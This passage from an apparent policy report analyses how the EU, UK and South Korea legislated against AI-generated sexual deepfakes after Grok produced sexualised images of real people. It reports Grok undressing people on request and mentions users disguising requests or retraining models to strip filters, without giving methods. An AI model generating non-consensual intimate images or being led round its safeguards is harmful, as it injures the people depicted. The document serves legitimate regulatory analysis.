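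The Commission was at first unconvinced that it needed a new prohibition. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had told four members of the European Parliament that existing laws, starting with the DSA, were already enough to ensure a degree of compliance.

Some member states and Parliament pushed for a ban. They could add it to a bill already before them, the "digital omnibus", which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. The bill's main purpose was to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems that were due to start on 2 August 2026. Governments that wanted the delay had to finish the law before then, which gave the ban's supporters leverage. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*, reported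 on 10 March that governments had added a ban to their draft position at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the bill.

In comments in a Council of the EU working paper, Finland opposed anything that could delay the bill, "such as adding new prohibited practices". Ireland supported using the bill to ban systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images.

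On 11 March the Commission confirmed, in a letter to a member of Parliament, that existing EU law, including the AI Act, did not ban AI systems capable of making such images. The same day, the main centre-right and centre-left groups in Parliament agreed to include a ban, which a coalition of 57 members had sought. The governments had already acted the day before, although The Next Web treated the letter as the political impetus for the amendment.

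Parliament adopted its position later in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its version would have banned any AI system that makes realistic images or videos showing "the intimate parts of an identifiable natural person" without consent (quoted in Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus update*). It exempted systems with effective safety measures. The governments' version also covered child sexual abuse material.

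Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, which the news agency AFP linked to the global outrage over Grok (*European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*AI Act*, European Parliament). Support was much lower than in March, but both votes were on the whole package, so they do not show how popular the ban was. The Council approved the text on 29 June (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started, and companies had until 2 December to comply with the ban.

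### What the ban covers

The first new point in Article 5 applies to AI systems that create or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing a real, identifiable person's "intimate parts" or that person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". Nobody may sell, supply or use such a system without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A second point covers child sexual abuse material, as an earlier EU directive defines it, with an exception for lawful work such as criminal investigations.

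A further paragraph narrows both bans. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, can break the rule in two ways. They can offer a system whose "intended purpose" is to make this material. They can also offer a system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and that lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". Those measures must reliably prevent the material and correct observed or reported misuse. Deployers, the people and organisations that use a system, break the rule only if they use it for the purpose of making the banned material.

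A dedicated nudification app falls under the first test, because its purpose is to undress people. The operator would probably argue that the person depicted consented. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide how courts read an EU law, call for reliable means of collecting and demonstrating that consent. A checkbox where the user claims to have permission hardly meets that standard, because it records nothing from the person in the photograph.

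Tick-boxes and pop-up warnings still appeared to be the main safeguard on the most popular sites when the ban began to apply. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited sites were accessible in Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a photorealistic image of a woman or man who did not exist. None refused on grounds of content, and six produced a nude image for free. Using images of nonexistent people avoided harming anyone, but it meant the test could not prove a breach, because the ban protects only identifiable people. Mantzarlis suggested that regulators might need a legal way to test the sites with donated photographs of real people. Results from a single day are also little guide to how well authorities will enforce the ban later.

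A general image model with weak filters falls under the second test. If it undresses people whenever a user asks, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider must add adequate safeguards or withdraw the system. The recitals measure adequacy against the state of the art and list examples such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A provider could not defend itself by saying it had built the model for other purposes. Grok's safeguards in early January would probably have been inadequate.

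But the definition of intimate parts excludes much of what Grok posted on X. The recitals list the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and expressly leave out realistic partial nudity that does not reveal these parts. A picture of a woman in a bikini is therefore outside the ban unless it shows sexually explicit activity. Studies of Grok mostly counted images of people in minimal clothing, including swimwear, so an unknown but probably large share of the millions of images would not have met the definition. The more explicit images from Grok's own app and website would have met it.

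The ban applies to systems rather than to single images, so a provider whose tool reliably produced explicit images would not be exempt because the tool also produced milder ones. However, the provider could comply by blocking nudity and still let users put strangers in bikinis. In January, AI Forensics had warned against definitions that focus on sexually explicit content, because images that put people in bikinis or remove a Muslim woman's hijab also harm them. Lawmakers chose the narrow wording to protect freedom of expression. A rule against every unflattering or revealing edit would affect far more lawful material, including images from fashion tools that let customers try on clothes.

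The rule is hardest to apply when a user tricks a general model that has good filters, for instance by disguising the request. The provider does not break the rule merely because a trick worked once. The recitals require safeguards that prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even against foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider risks breaking the rule if it does not fix a trick that is widely known, works repeatedly and needs no technical skill. Retraining a downloadable model to remove its filters would probably count as significant technical modification, and then the original provider would not be responsible.

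The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so the ban would not normally apply to a man at home who gets around a model's safeguards to make a fake nude from a colleague's photograph. He may still have committed a crime under national law, and the Act does not prevent his prosecution. The EU thus put its new duty mainly on the companies that supply the tools, whereas South Korea's 2024 offence applies to individuals who possess or watch the images.

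*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (a network of campaign groups), Amnesty International and others, acknowledges that the ban's wording tries to separate intended, foreseeable and deliberate misuse, but warns that it could still cover too much. The paper's concern is that providers would become liable whenever someone broke a general-purpose system's safeguards, and would respond by filtering out lawful material, including sexual health information and the work of consenting adults. The text does not impose liability that broadly, but a cautious company might still over-filter because nobody yet knows what "reliably prevent" will mean in practice. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

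National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The amended Act makes the AI Office responsible for AI systems embedded in very large platforms and for most systems a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Grok's account on X and its separate app should therefore come under the same authority, which would close the gap AI Forensics identified between them.

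### The postponed duties and the dispute over procedure

Under the same regulation, providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, have until 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to meet the AI Act's requirements. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the dates moved because the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. The Commission had proposed to start the duties only after it confirmed that standards were ready, but Cuatrecasas notes that the Council and Parliament insisted on fixed dates.

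EDRi argued for responding to the late standards with guidance and money, not a delay. It also warned that the new dates reward companies for selling early. A system already on the market by the deadline can escape the full duties until its design changes significantly. The people who lose protection in the meantime are harder to picture than the women in the Grok images. They include job applicants and migrants whom a faulty system might reject without their knowing.

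EDRi's complaint about the ban itself was mainly procedural. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year, and EDRi said that new bans should be added through that review. The omnibus was supposed to deal with technical simplification, and by using it, lawmakers added the ban in a rush and without adequately consulting the people most affected. EDRi also suspected that a "headline ban" would make a deregulatory package look protective. It pointed out that lawmakers had left other gaps alone, such as the use of emotion recognition in policing and migration, because those harms attract less political and media attention, an argument close to the distortion view.

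The lawmakers answered part of this in the recitals, where they cited Article 112's requirement to keep the list under review and described an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition". They also argued that the ban would clarify companies' obligations, which tied it to the omnibus's stated aim of making the Act easier to apply. Michael McNamara, who negotiated the file for Parliament's civil liberties committee, said the law extended some timelines while "strengthening protections where possible". Arba Kokalari, his counterpart on the internal market committee, described the delays more bluntly, telling entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

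The lawmakers have the better argument on speed. The Commission's review of prohibited practices had already missed a deadline in August 2025, The Next Web reported, and in March 2026 the Commission expected to finish it in April. Even a prompt review could only have led to a proposal, which Parliament and the Council would have had to negotiate from the beginning. EDRi's point about consultation is stronger. A public consultation could have tested the disputed terms, above all what counts as "intimate" and "adequate", before the ban became law. The Commission began consulting on its guidelines only when the ban started to apply.

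### Whether Grok changed the law or only its date

The ban first appeared in the drafts in March, which is good evidence that the Grok scandal changed the content of the 2026 regulation. The final text was also more detailed than the Council's or Parliament's version, as Cuatrecasas notes, so negotiators were still working out the rule in the spring. The Commission, which alone can propose most EU laws, changed its position too. Virkkunen still thought existing law was sufficient after the scandal broke, but by December was saying that removing images after the harm was "not nearly enough".

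It is less clear whether the ban would have happened without Grok. Sexual deepfakes were already a familiar problem. One forum for them, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to researchers whom Conger and colleagues cited. The Commission's overdue review might have recommended a ban anyway. The Next Web wrote that France and Spain had championed one "throughout" the omnibus negotiations. If that includes the weeks between the proposal in November and the first Grok images, both governments wanted a ban before the incident.

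Without a specific earlier text, a general wish for a ban would be weak support for the view that the Grok images were only the occasion for it. The legislative history shows no such text before March 2026. On the present evidence, the images led the EU to add a new rule to this regulation, and may have brought forward a ban that it would eventually have adopted.

Lawmakers could add the ban quickly because they already had a bill with a deadline, the omnibus. Balleisen's observation that change after a crisis often takes a decade assumes that lawmakers start from nothing. This part of the story does fit the occasion view, except that supporters of the ban were using a bill written for a different purpose.

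### The case against X under the Digital Services Act

The new ban took effect eleven months after the images spread and does not cover what xAI did in January, so any EU penalty for that must come under older law. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, after two members of the French parliament complained. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and it then opened a formal investigation under the DSA. The fine for a breach can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules.

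The Grok case depends largely on X's duty to assess the risks of its own service. According to Vergnolle, who is studying the case, none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. AI Forensics found that X named generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not explicitly mention Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concluded from how the two services fit together that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. X and Grok's developer, xAI, belong to the same company, which makes it hard to treat Grok as an outsider's product.

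The amended AI Act makes this point more important. Its recitals make a very large platform's DSA risk assessment the "first point of entry" for AI systems embedded in the platform. If X can leave Grok out of that assessment, the AI Office has little to start from, although it can still investigate on its own.

The Commission had still not decided the Grok case in early December 2026. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported that in July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, but on 3 December Vergnolle described the Grok investigation as a test to come. She also noted intense pressure from the US administration to enforce the DSA less strictly. Since the Commission ordered X to preserve its documents, the EU had negotiated, passed and begun to apply a new prohibition.

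Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing the existing ones vigorously. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh said that sexual AI images on X went well beyond Grok, that X had blocked the group's research into them, and that the Commission needed to do more. Their criticism is fair about X, since the DSA already applied to it. It is weaker for Grok's own app and the small nudification sites, which the DSA's duties for very large platforms do not cover directly.

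The Commission is now using the DSA alongside the AI Act's ban on nudification apps, because many people find the apps through large platforms. On 2 December it sent DSA requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking what they were doing to keep the apps from spreading through their services.

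## The United Kingdom: chatbots and the gap in the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act applied to the pictures Grok posted on X, but its rules on illegal content did not apply to pictures that people made in the Grok app and kept there. The EU responded to a similar gap by banning the systems themselves. The UK Parliament passed several narrower measures and gave ministers the power to deal with chatbots later.

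### Which chatbots the Act covers

On 3 February 2026 Ofcom (2026) explained which chatbots it could regulate. The Act broadly covers user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot is completely outside the Act only if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer, and it cannot generate pornography.

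A chatbot that fails one of these tests comes under the Act only in part. The Part 3 duties on illegal content and children's safety apply to content that users share with each other or find through a search. Part 5 requires services that publish pornography to check that viewers are adults. So if a chatbot makes a picture for one person without searching the internet, Part 3 does not apply, whatever the picture shows. If the picture is pornographic, the provider must keep children from seeing it, but the Act does not require the provider to stop an adult from making it. The picture may still be illegal under other laws, as any sexual image of a child is.

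Whether the Act applies therefore depends on how a product works, not on how much harm it can do. A chatbot can count as a search service when it looks up the news, but Part 3 doesn't cover the pictures it makes. If the company lets users share those pictures with each other, Part 3 covers the shared ones. Hanson and Levitt (2026), the ministers handling the government's crime bill in the House of Lords, called this an "uneven application" to generative AI in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*.

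The Act covered Grok's account on X because X is a user-to-user service and other users could see what the account posted. Ofcom could therefore ask whether X had assessed the risk of such images and removed them quickly. For the standalone Grok service, Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images", but it was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks under Part 5. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, therefore slightly overstated Ofcom's position when it recorded a decision that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Ofcom had already used Part 5 to investigate whether Novi, which runs a companion chatbot service, had adequate age checks, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*.

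The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, could go further. On 3 February it opened its own investigation of both X and xAI, covering Grok's development as well as its use. It asked, among other things, whether the companies had built in safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom first responded by directing its enforcement under the existing Act at X. It contacted the company on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into X's risk assessments, its measures to prevent and remove illegal content, and its protection of children from pornography. Ofcom also sent X legally binding requests for information. In February it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices under Ofcom's control.

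On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include those on intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It stopped pursuing the children's duties without making a finding on them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that unverified accounts could, in some circumstances, still reach pornography behind X's age gate. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom noted that the fault was "not directly related" to the reports about Grok.

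The case was still open at the start of December 2026, almost eleven months after it began. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision, which must come before any fine and gives the company a chance to respond. Ofcom had promised another update before the end of the year.

An investigation can change a company's behaviour before the regulator reaches a decision. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs that X was an early example of a service that "has changed", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). But it is hard to know how much Ofcom contributed, since X restricted Grok in January while several governments were threatening action or blocking it. The restrictions were also incomplete. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people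 even when users said the subjects had not consented.

Ofcom has no quick way to stop a service while it investigates. It can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but only if the site is still breaking its duties. A company can therefore cause serious harm and then avoid a blocking order by changing its product. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, explains that even a temporary order needs about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, suggested a new power to make a service provider act on an interim basis in urgent cases.

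### The offence ministers had not yet started

The first change to the law in force did not require a new Act. On 6 February 2026, ministers brought into force the offences of creating non-consensual intimate images and asking someone else to create them. Both were in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which Parliament had passed the previous summer. Sharing such images was already a crime. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* says the Grok controversy prompted the government to act after critics had accused it of "dragging its heels".

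Here the incident changed only the date the offence took effect, as the occasion view would predict. The earlier delay also mattered to the people in the Grok pictures, because during the worst weeks a user who made an intimate image of an adult but did not share it was not committing this offence.

### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

The government put its other measures into a large crime and policing bill already before the House of Lords. The bill became law on 29 April as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Three of its provisions relate directly to the Grok case, and they have different origins.

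The Act created a new offence of making, adapting, supplying or offering "a thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images. A thing can be a program, a file or a service. The prosecution must show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker or supplier had provided the thing for that use. It does not have to prove what the maker intended. The accused has a defence if they prove they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and company officers who agreed to the offence or knowingly allowed it are also guilty.

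A company that stores a nudification tool for someone else, such as an app store or a site that hosts AI models, does not commit the offence if it did not know what the tool was and removes it promptly once it does. After a member of the public or a regulator reports the tool, the company can no longer say it did not know.

The government had decided to ban nudification tools before the Grok images spread. In an earlier letter, dated 23 February, Hanson and Levitt traced the ban to the government's Violence Against Women and Girls Strategy, published in December 2025, and to an amendment from Baroness Bertin. The images may still have helped the clause through Parliament. The offence came into force on 29 June.

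The second provision gives social media and search services 48 hours to take down an intimate image, or remove it from search results, after the person in it complains. Under section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a friend or lawyer can also complain on that person's behalf. The service must also remove any copies it identifies, including ones that are substantially the same. It may refuse if it concludes that the image is not an illegal intimate image or that the complainant is neither the subject nor their representative. Anyone who has made a report can use a faster complaints procedure.

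This duty amended the Online Safety Act itself. The prime minister announced it on 19 February, after the scandal (Hanson, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). But the End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026) credited a campaign by survivors of image-based abuse. The Grok images may have given the campaigners an opportunity, but the images were not the only reason people demanded the change. Like the nudification offence, the duty came into force on 29 June.

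The third provision is the only one that could bring private conversations with chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. On 16 February the government announced that it would close what Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) called a "legal loophole". The text followed on 2 March as an amendment to the crime bill. The amendment gave the secretary of state the power to write the new duties in regulations, but did not set them out itself.

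Before Grok, the technology secretary had told MPs on 3 December 2025 that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots, and peers had proposed amendments. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* records Baroness Berger supporting two that aimed to stop chatbots producing illegal content. But the government's text appeared only after Ofcom had said publicly that it could not investigate private image-making on the standalone Grok service. The new power matches that gap, which is the best evidence in the UK for the correction view.

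### What the power allows, and whether ministers have used it

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. It lets the secretary of state amend that Act to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content and of AI services being used to commit or help commit "priority offences", the serious crimes to which the Act gives special weight. An AI service is any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if that is only a small part of the service.

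Regulations could apply the existing duties on illegal content to chatbots, or create similar duties. They could cover how a company designs its service as well as what the service produces, and could include foreign services with links to the UK. They could also let Ofcom demand information, issue fines and write a code of practice for chatbots. Ministers could exempt some kinds of service.

The power has existed since 29 April 2026, but ministers did not appear to have used it by early December. They had no draft regulations before Parliament, so there are no chatbot rules to examine yet. Parliament required the secretary of state to report on progress by 31 December unless draft regulations came first, but set no deadline for the regulations.

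Ofcom and ministers have meanwhile tightened the rules for services already covered. In September Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes. In November Murray (2026), the minister for online safety, told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* about amendments to four codes and one new code. The codes recommend hash matching, which compares images with a database of known illegal ones, and other technology to detect new child sexual abuse material. Hash matching can stop a known image from circulating again, but it cannot recognise one that a model has just generated. The codes apply to user-to-user and search services, so they do not close the chatbot gap.

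Another law may affect chatbots sooner. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which lets ministers restrict children's use of social media. *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, June 2026) reported that the planned restrictions were expected to extend to AI chatbots. Because such rules protect young users from a service, they would do little for a woman whose photograph an adult had uploaded to it.

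### The dispute over the power

On 18 March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* explains. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act's regulatory system. The House of Commons rejected the Lords' proposal on 14 April, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*.

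A clear advantage of a criminal offence is that Parliament would have settled its wording in public, and it would not have depended on ministers acting later. But a chatbot's output is hard to predict, and a developer can take sensible precautions and still miss something. Regulation lets Ofcom ask whether a company's precautions were reasonable and tell it what to improve, without treating every failure as a crime.

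One objection, associated with Lorna Woods, is that the power lets ministers add rules nobody foresaw, with little scrutiny. Woods is an emeritus professor of internet law at the University of Essex who helped develop the Online Safety Act. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* also highlighted the power's breadth, noting that ministers can amend "any provision" of the Act. British lawyers call this a Henry VIII power because it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulation.

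The government defended the power in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026). Ministers wanted to act quickly once they had evidence, "rather than waiting for another suitable bill". They said they could not put detailed duties in the bill because they had not yet consulted on which measures would work. They called the power "constrained and predictable", since it serves only the two stated purposes and the new duties would resemble existing ones. Both Houses must approve any regulations before they take effect.

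Those limits leave ministers a lot of room. They cannot use the power against content that is merely offensive, and they cannot rewrite the Act's definition of harm. But regulations may, among other things, change the Act's other definitions, extend its rules on fraudulent advertising to AI services, and give ministers a further power to set the thresholds for who must comply. A parliamentary vote is a limited check, because members can approve or reject regulations but normally cannot amend them. A member who supports a rule on sexual images but dislikes another rule in the same package has to accept both or neither.

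Events so far do not support the argument about speed. Seven months after the power came into force, ministers had made no rules under it, while the EU had negotiated a ban and begun to apply it. Ministers can reply that consultation takes time under any method, and that the power still means they won't need a new bill afterwards. That is a fair point about future incidents, but it does less to justify the breadth of the power, because Parliament could have written a basic duty into the Act and left only the details to ministers.

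The government's memorandum says that chatbots work differently from social media and need "more tailored duties". A social network can take down a post and ban the person who uploaded it, but with a private chatbot there is often no post to take down. The most useful measures are instead training the model to refuse, filtering its output and testing it before release. Even Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at the law firm Pinsent Masons who considers the Act already too prescriptive, said that chatbots probably need their own rules. His concern is that adding them to a long and detailed statute will make it harder to follow. A separate law on AI would be tidier but would need the new bill that ministers were trying to avoid.

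### The model or the service that carried it

The Grok scandal happened because millions of people could edit strangers' photographs with a capable image model that had weak safeguards. The British measures address different parts of this problem.

| Measure | Form | Start | Who is responsible | Does it cover a private image from a standalone chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's investigation of X | Enforcement shift | 12 January 2026 | X | No |
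| Offence of creating an intimate image | Dormant provision | 6 February 2026 | Mainly the user | Yes, if it shows an adult |
| Power over AI services | Delegated power | 29 April 2026 | AI companies, once ministers make regulations | Not yet |
| Nudification-tool offence | New offence in another statute | 29 June 2026 | Makers and suppliers | Yes, if the tool meets the "reasonable person" test |
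| 48-hour removal duty | Amendment to the Online Safety Act | 29 June 2026 | Social media and search services | Only if someone shares it there |

Measures against the carrier still have value. Much of the harm on X came from Grok posting the pictures publicly, under the victim's own photograph. A faster takedown would have limited that harm, but strangers can copy a picture within minutes, long before a 48-hour deadline expires. The 48 hours also start only when the victim finds the picture and reports it.

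The nudification offence applies most directly to the model itself. It fits a dedicated undressing app well, but whether it covers a general model such as Grok is much less certain. Burton raised this question in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* when the government confirmed its plans. A company could say that it supplied a general assistant which some people misused. A prosecutor could answer that, once a product has publicly produced sexual images of real people on request for weeks, a reasonable person would see that as one of its purposes. The "all reasonable steps" defence would then depend on the safeguards. The EU ban is clearer because it expressly covers systems that foreseeably make such images, even if that is not their purpose.

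The British offence applies to acts abroad by UK nationals and by bodies formed under UK law, but xAI is an American company. Prosecutors would therefore probably have to show that xAI supplied the tool in England and Wales, perhaps by offering it to users there. No court has settled the point.

A separate offence in the same Act covers AI models that someone has "optimised" to create child sexual abuse material, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It deals with deliberate misuse, so it would not normally cover a general model with poor filters.

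Regulations under section 216A could address weak safeguards directly, because they can impose duties on the design of a service. The power applies only to internet services, so the law would have to rely on the criminal offences when a person downloads an image model and runs it at home. For online chatbots, though, the power covers what Ofcom said in February it could not address. Until ministers use it, Ofcom would face the same obstacle if another standalone chatbot began to make illegal images for its users in private.

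## South Korea: deepfake crimes, Grok and the AI Basic Act

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, was about to take effect when the Grok images spread, so the country is a good test of whether a prominent incident is enough to change such a law. The National Assembly had already shown that it could act fast when it rewrote the criminal law on sexual deepfakes in 2024, about five weeks after a scandal broke. In 2026 the media regulator wrote to X about Grok, but the Assembly does not appear to have changed the Act in response.

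### The Telegram scandal of 2024

In late August 2024 the newspaper Hankyoreh described a channel on the messaging app Telegram with about 220,000 members. When a user uploaded a photograph of a woman, a bot returned a nude image of her within seconds. Other chat rooms focused on particular schools and universities. Members posted a classmate's or teacher's photograph, often with her name, and others turned it into a sexual image or passed it on. Students circulated lists of schools they believed had victims, and many deleted their own photographs from social media. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the deepfakes mostly showed underage girls.

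The Assembly had first made sexual deepfakes a crime in 2020, after the "Nth Room" case, in which men on Telegram blackmailed women and girls into sending sexual images of themselves. Under the 2020 law, prosecutors had to prove that the maker meant to distribute the image, and it was not a crime to save or watch a deepfake of an adult. Most members of a Telegram room could therefore look at such deepfakes with little legal risk.

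President Yoon Suk Yeol called for a crackdown on 27 August, and police began a seven-month special operation the next day. On 26 September the Assembly closed both gaps. It dropped the requirement of intent to distribute and raised the maximum sentence for making a sexual deepfake from five years in prison to seven. Anyone who possesses, buys, saves or watches one now faces up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won. A committee had limited this offence to people who acted "knowingly", but the Assembly removed the word before the final vote because critics feared that suspects would deny knowing. The changes took effect on 16 October. Since June 2025 police have also been able to work undercover when the victims are adults, as they already could when the victims were children.

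Police figures show a steep rise in reported cases.

| Period | Reported deepfake sex crimes | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 | 13 |
| 2023 | 180 | 15 |
| January to July 2024 | 297 | 42 |
| August to October 2024 | 624 | 208 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | 129 |

In 2024, police had arrested 178 people by the end of July, 474 by the end of October and 682 by the end of the year. About four in five of the 682 were teenagers.

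The new law can explain almost none of the 921 reports and 474 arrests from January to October 2024, although Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* presents them as a result of it. The law was in force for only the last two weeks of that period and could not apply to earlier acts. The publicity and the police operation are better explanations. Reports then stayed far above their old level for a year, possibly because victims had become more willing to come forward or because the crime had become more common. The figures therefore do not show whether the law deterred anyone.

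The amendment is still good evidence for the correction view, because the new offences cover the conduct that the scandal exposed and the 2020 law had missed. But they punish people who make or watch the images, and put no duty on Telegram or on a company whose AI model produces them.

### What the AI Basic Act could do about Grok

By January 2026, a person in South Korea who used Grok to undress a stranger in a photo was probably committing a crime. The criminal statute covers images altered against a person's will in a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. That definition is broader than the EU's, which lists intimate parts, so a court could apply it to some of the bikini pictures. The obvious law to apply to xAI itself was the AI Basic Act, which was due to take effect on 22 January.

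The Korea Times' *Can Korea's AI law stop deepfake crimes* (2026) reports that the AI Basic Act requires providers to label AI-generated content and to put a visible mark on deepfakes that are hard to tell from reality. If a provider doesn't, the Ministry of Science and ICT can order a correction. A provider that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,300), a tiny fraction of the maximum under the EU's ban.

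A labelling duty would have done little for the women in the pictures, because xAI could have complied fully while Grok kept generating images that undressed people. Labels keep viewers from mistaking a fake for a real photograph, but on X everyone could already see that Grok had made the images.

The Act's heavier duties did not fit much better. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations must identify risks and prepare emergency plans, according to Digital Today's *AI Basic Law to take effect in January*. That duty depends on a system's size and does not specifically address sexual images. Other duties apply to "high-impact" AI in listed fields such as public services and the assessment of school pupils. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, shows that the government can add fields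 by presidential decree if they significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The government could have tried to use this power for image generators without waiting for the Assembly, but this would have imposed risk-management duties rather than a ban.

The Act also applies to foreign companies, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) confirms. The larger ones must appoint a representative in the country. The threshold is 1 trillion won in annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services or a million daily users in South Korea. The Korea Times noted that the representative's tasks do not specifically include labelling deepfakes, which could slow any response. Jung Chang-woo, a lawyer at the firm Lee & Ko, told the paper that it was hard to do more than fine a foreign company that would not cooperate.

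The Ministry of Science and ICT had already decided not to issue fines for at least a year. It announced this in November 2025 in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* and confirmed it on 21 January 2026, three weeks into the Grok scandal. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported that the ministry would investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or national damage. Sexual images of real people made without their consent could plausibly count as a rights violation, which would have allowed the ministry to investigate if Grok kept producing them after 22 January. An official had told The Korea Times a week earlier that "we will watch the situation for now to allow for self-correction".

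### The notice to X

The Korea Media and Communications Commission (KMCC), the country's media regulator, acted before the AI Basic Act took effect. On 14 January it notified X that it should add safeguards against illegal acts through Grok and reply with a plan to protect young users, including limits on their access. AJP's *Korea moves fast on Grok as global deepfake backlash grows* reported that the commission also asked X to explain Grok's training data, its content filters and who was accountable for the service.

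The commission relied on an older statute, the Information and Communications Network Act. Digital Today explained that under that law X names a youth protection officer and sends the commission data every year, and that the commission now wanted additional data about Grok. This helps explain why the notice focused on minors, although most of the people in the Grok images were adult women. For adults, the commission pointed to criminal law, warning that making non-consensual sexual deepfakes is a crime, according to a Yonhap news agency report in Free Press Journal's *South Korea Asks Social Media Platform X To Safeguard Minors* (2026).

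Sources disagree on whether the notice was an order or a request. Digital Policy Alert's *Media and Communications Commission ordered X to establish safety measures* classes it as an order and an interim ruling in an investigation. The Korean news reports describe a request, as does Asia Business Daily's *Broadcasting, Media, and Communications Committee Requests Safety Measures for Youth Protection*, published the day of the announcement. "Request" is probably closer to the commission's own account, but the notice was a shift in enforcement either way.

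### Amendments to the AI Basic Act

The Assembly first amended the AI Basic Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. The amendment merged nine bills, MLex (2025) reported. It gave a legal basis to the renamed presidential committee on AI and to a national AI research institute, encouraged public bodies to adopt AI, and improved access for vulnerable groups such as people with disabilities. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*, linked the amendment to President Lee Jae Myung's drive to promote AI. Most of it took effect with the Act in January, and the parts on public purchasing and vulnerable groups followed on 21 July, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

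The Assembly passed its bill the day before the number of Grok images surged, too early to add a ban in response. The equivalent EU bill was still open, so supporters of a ban could attach it to that bill.

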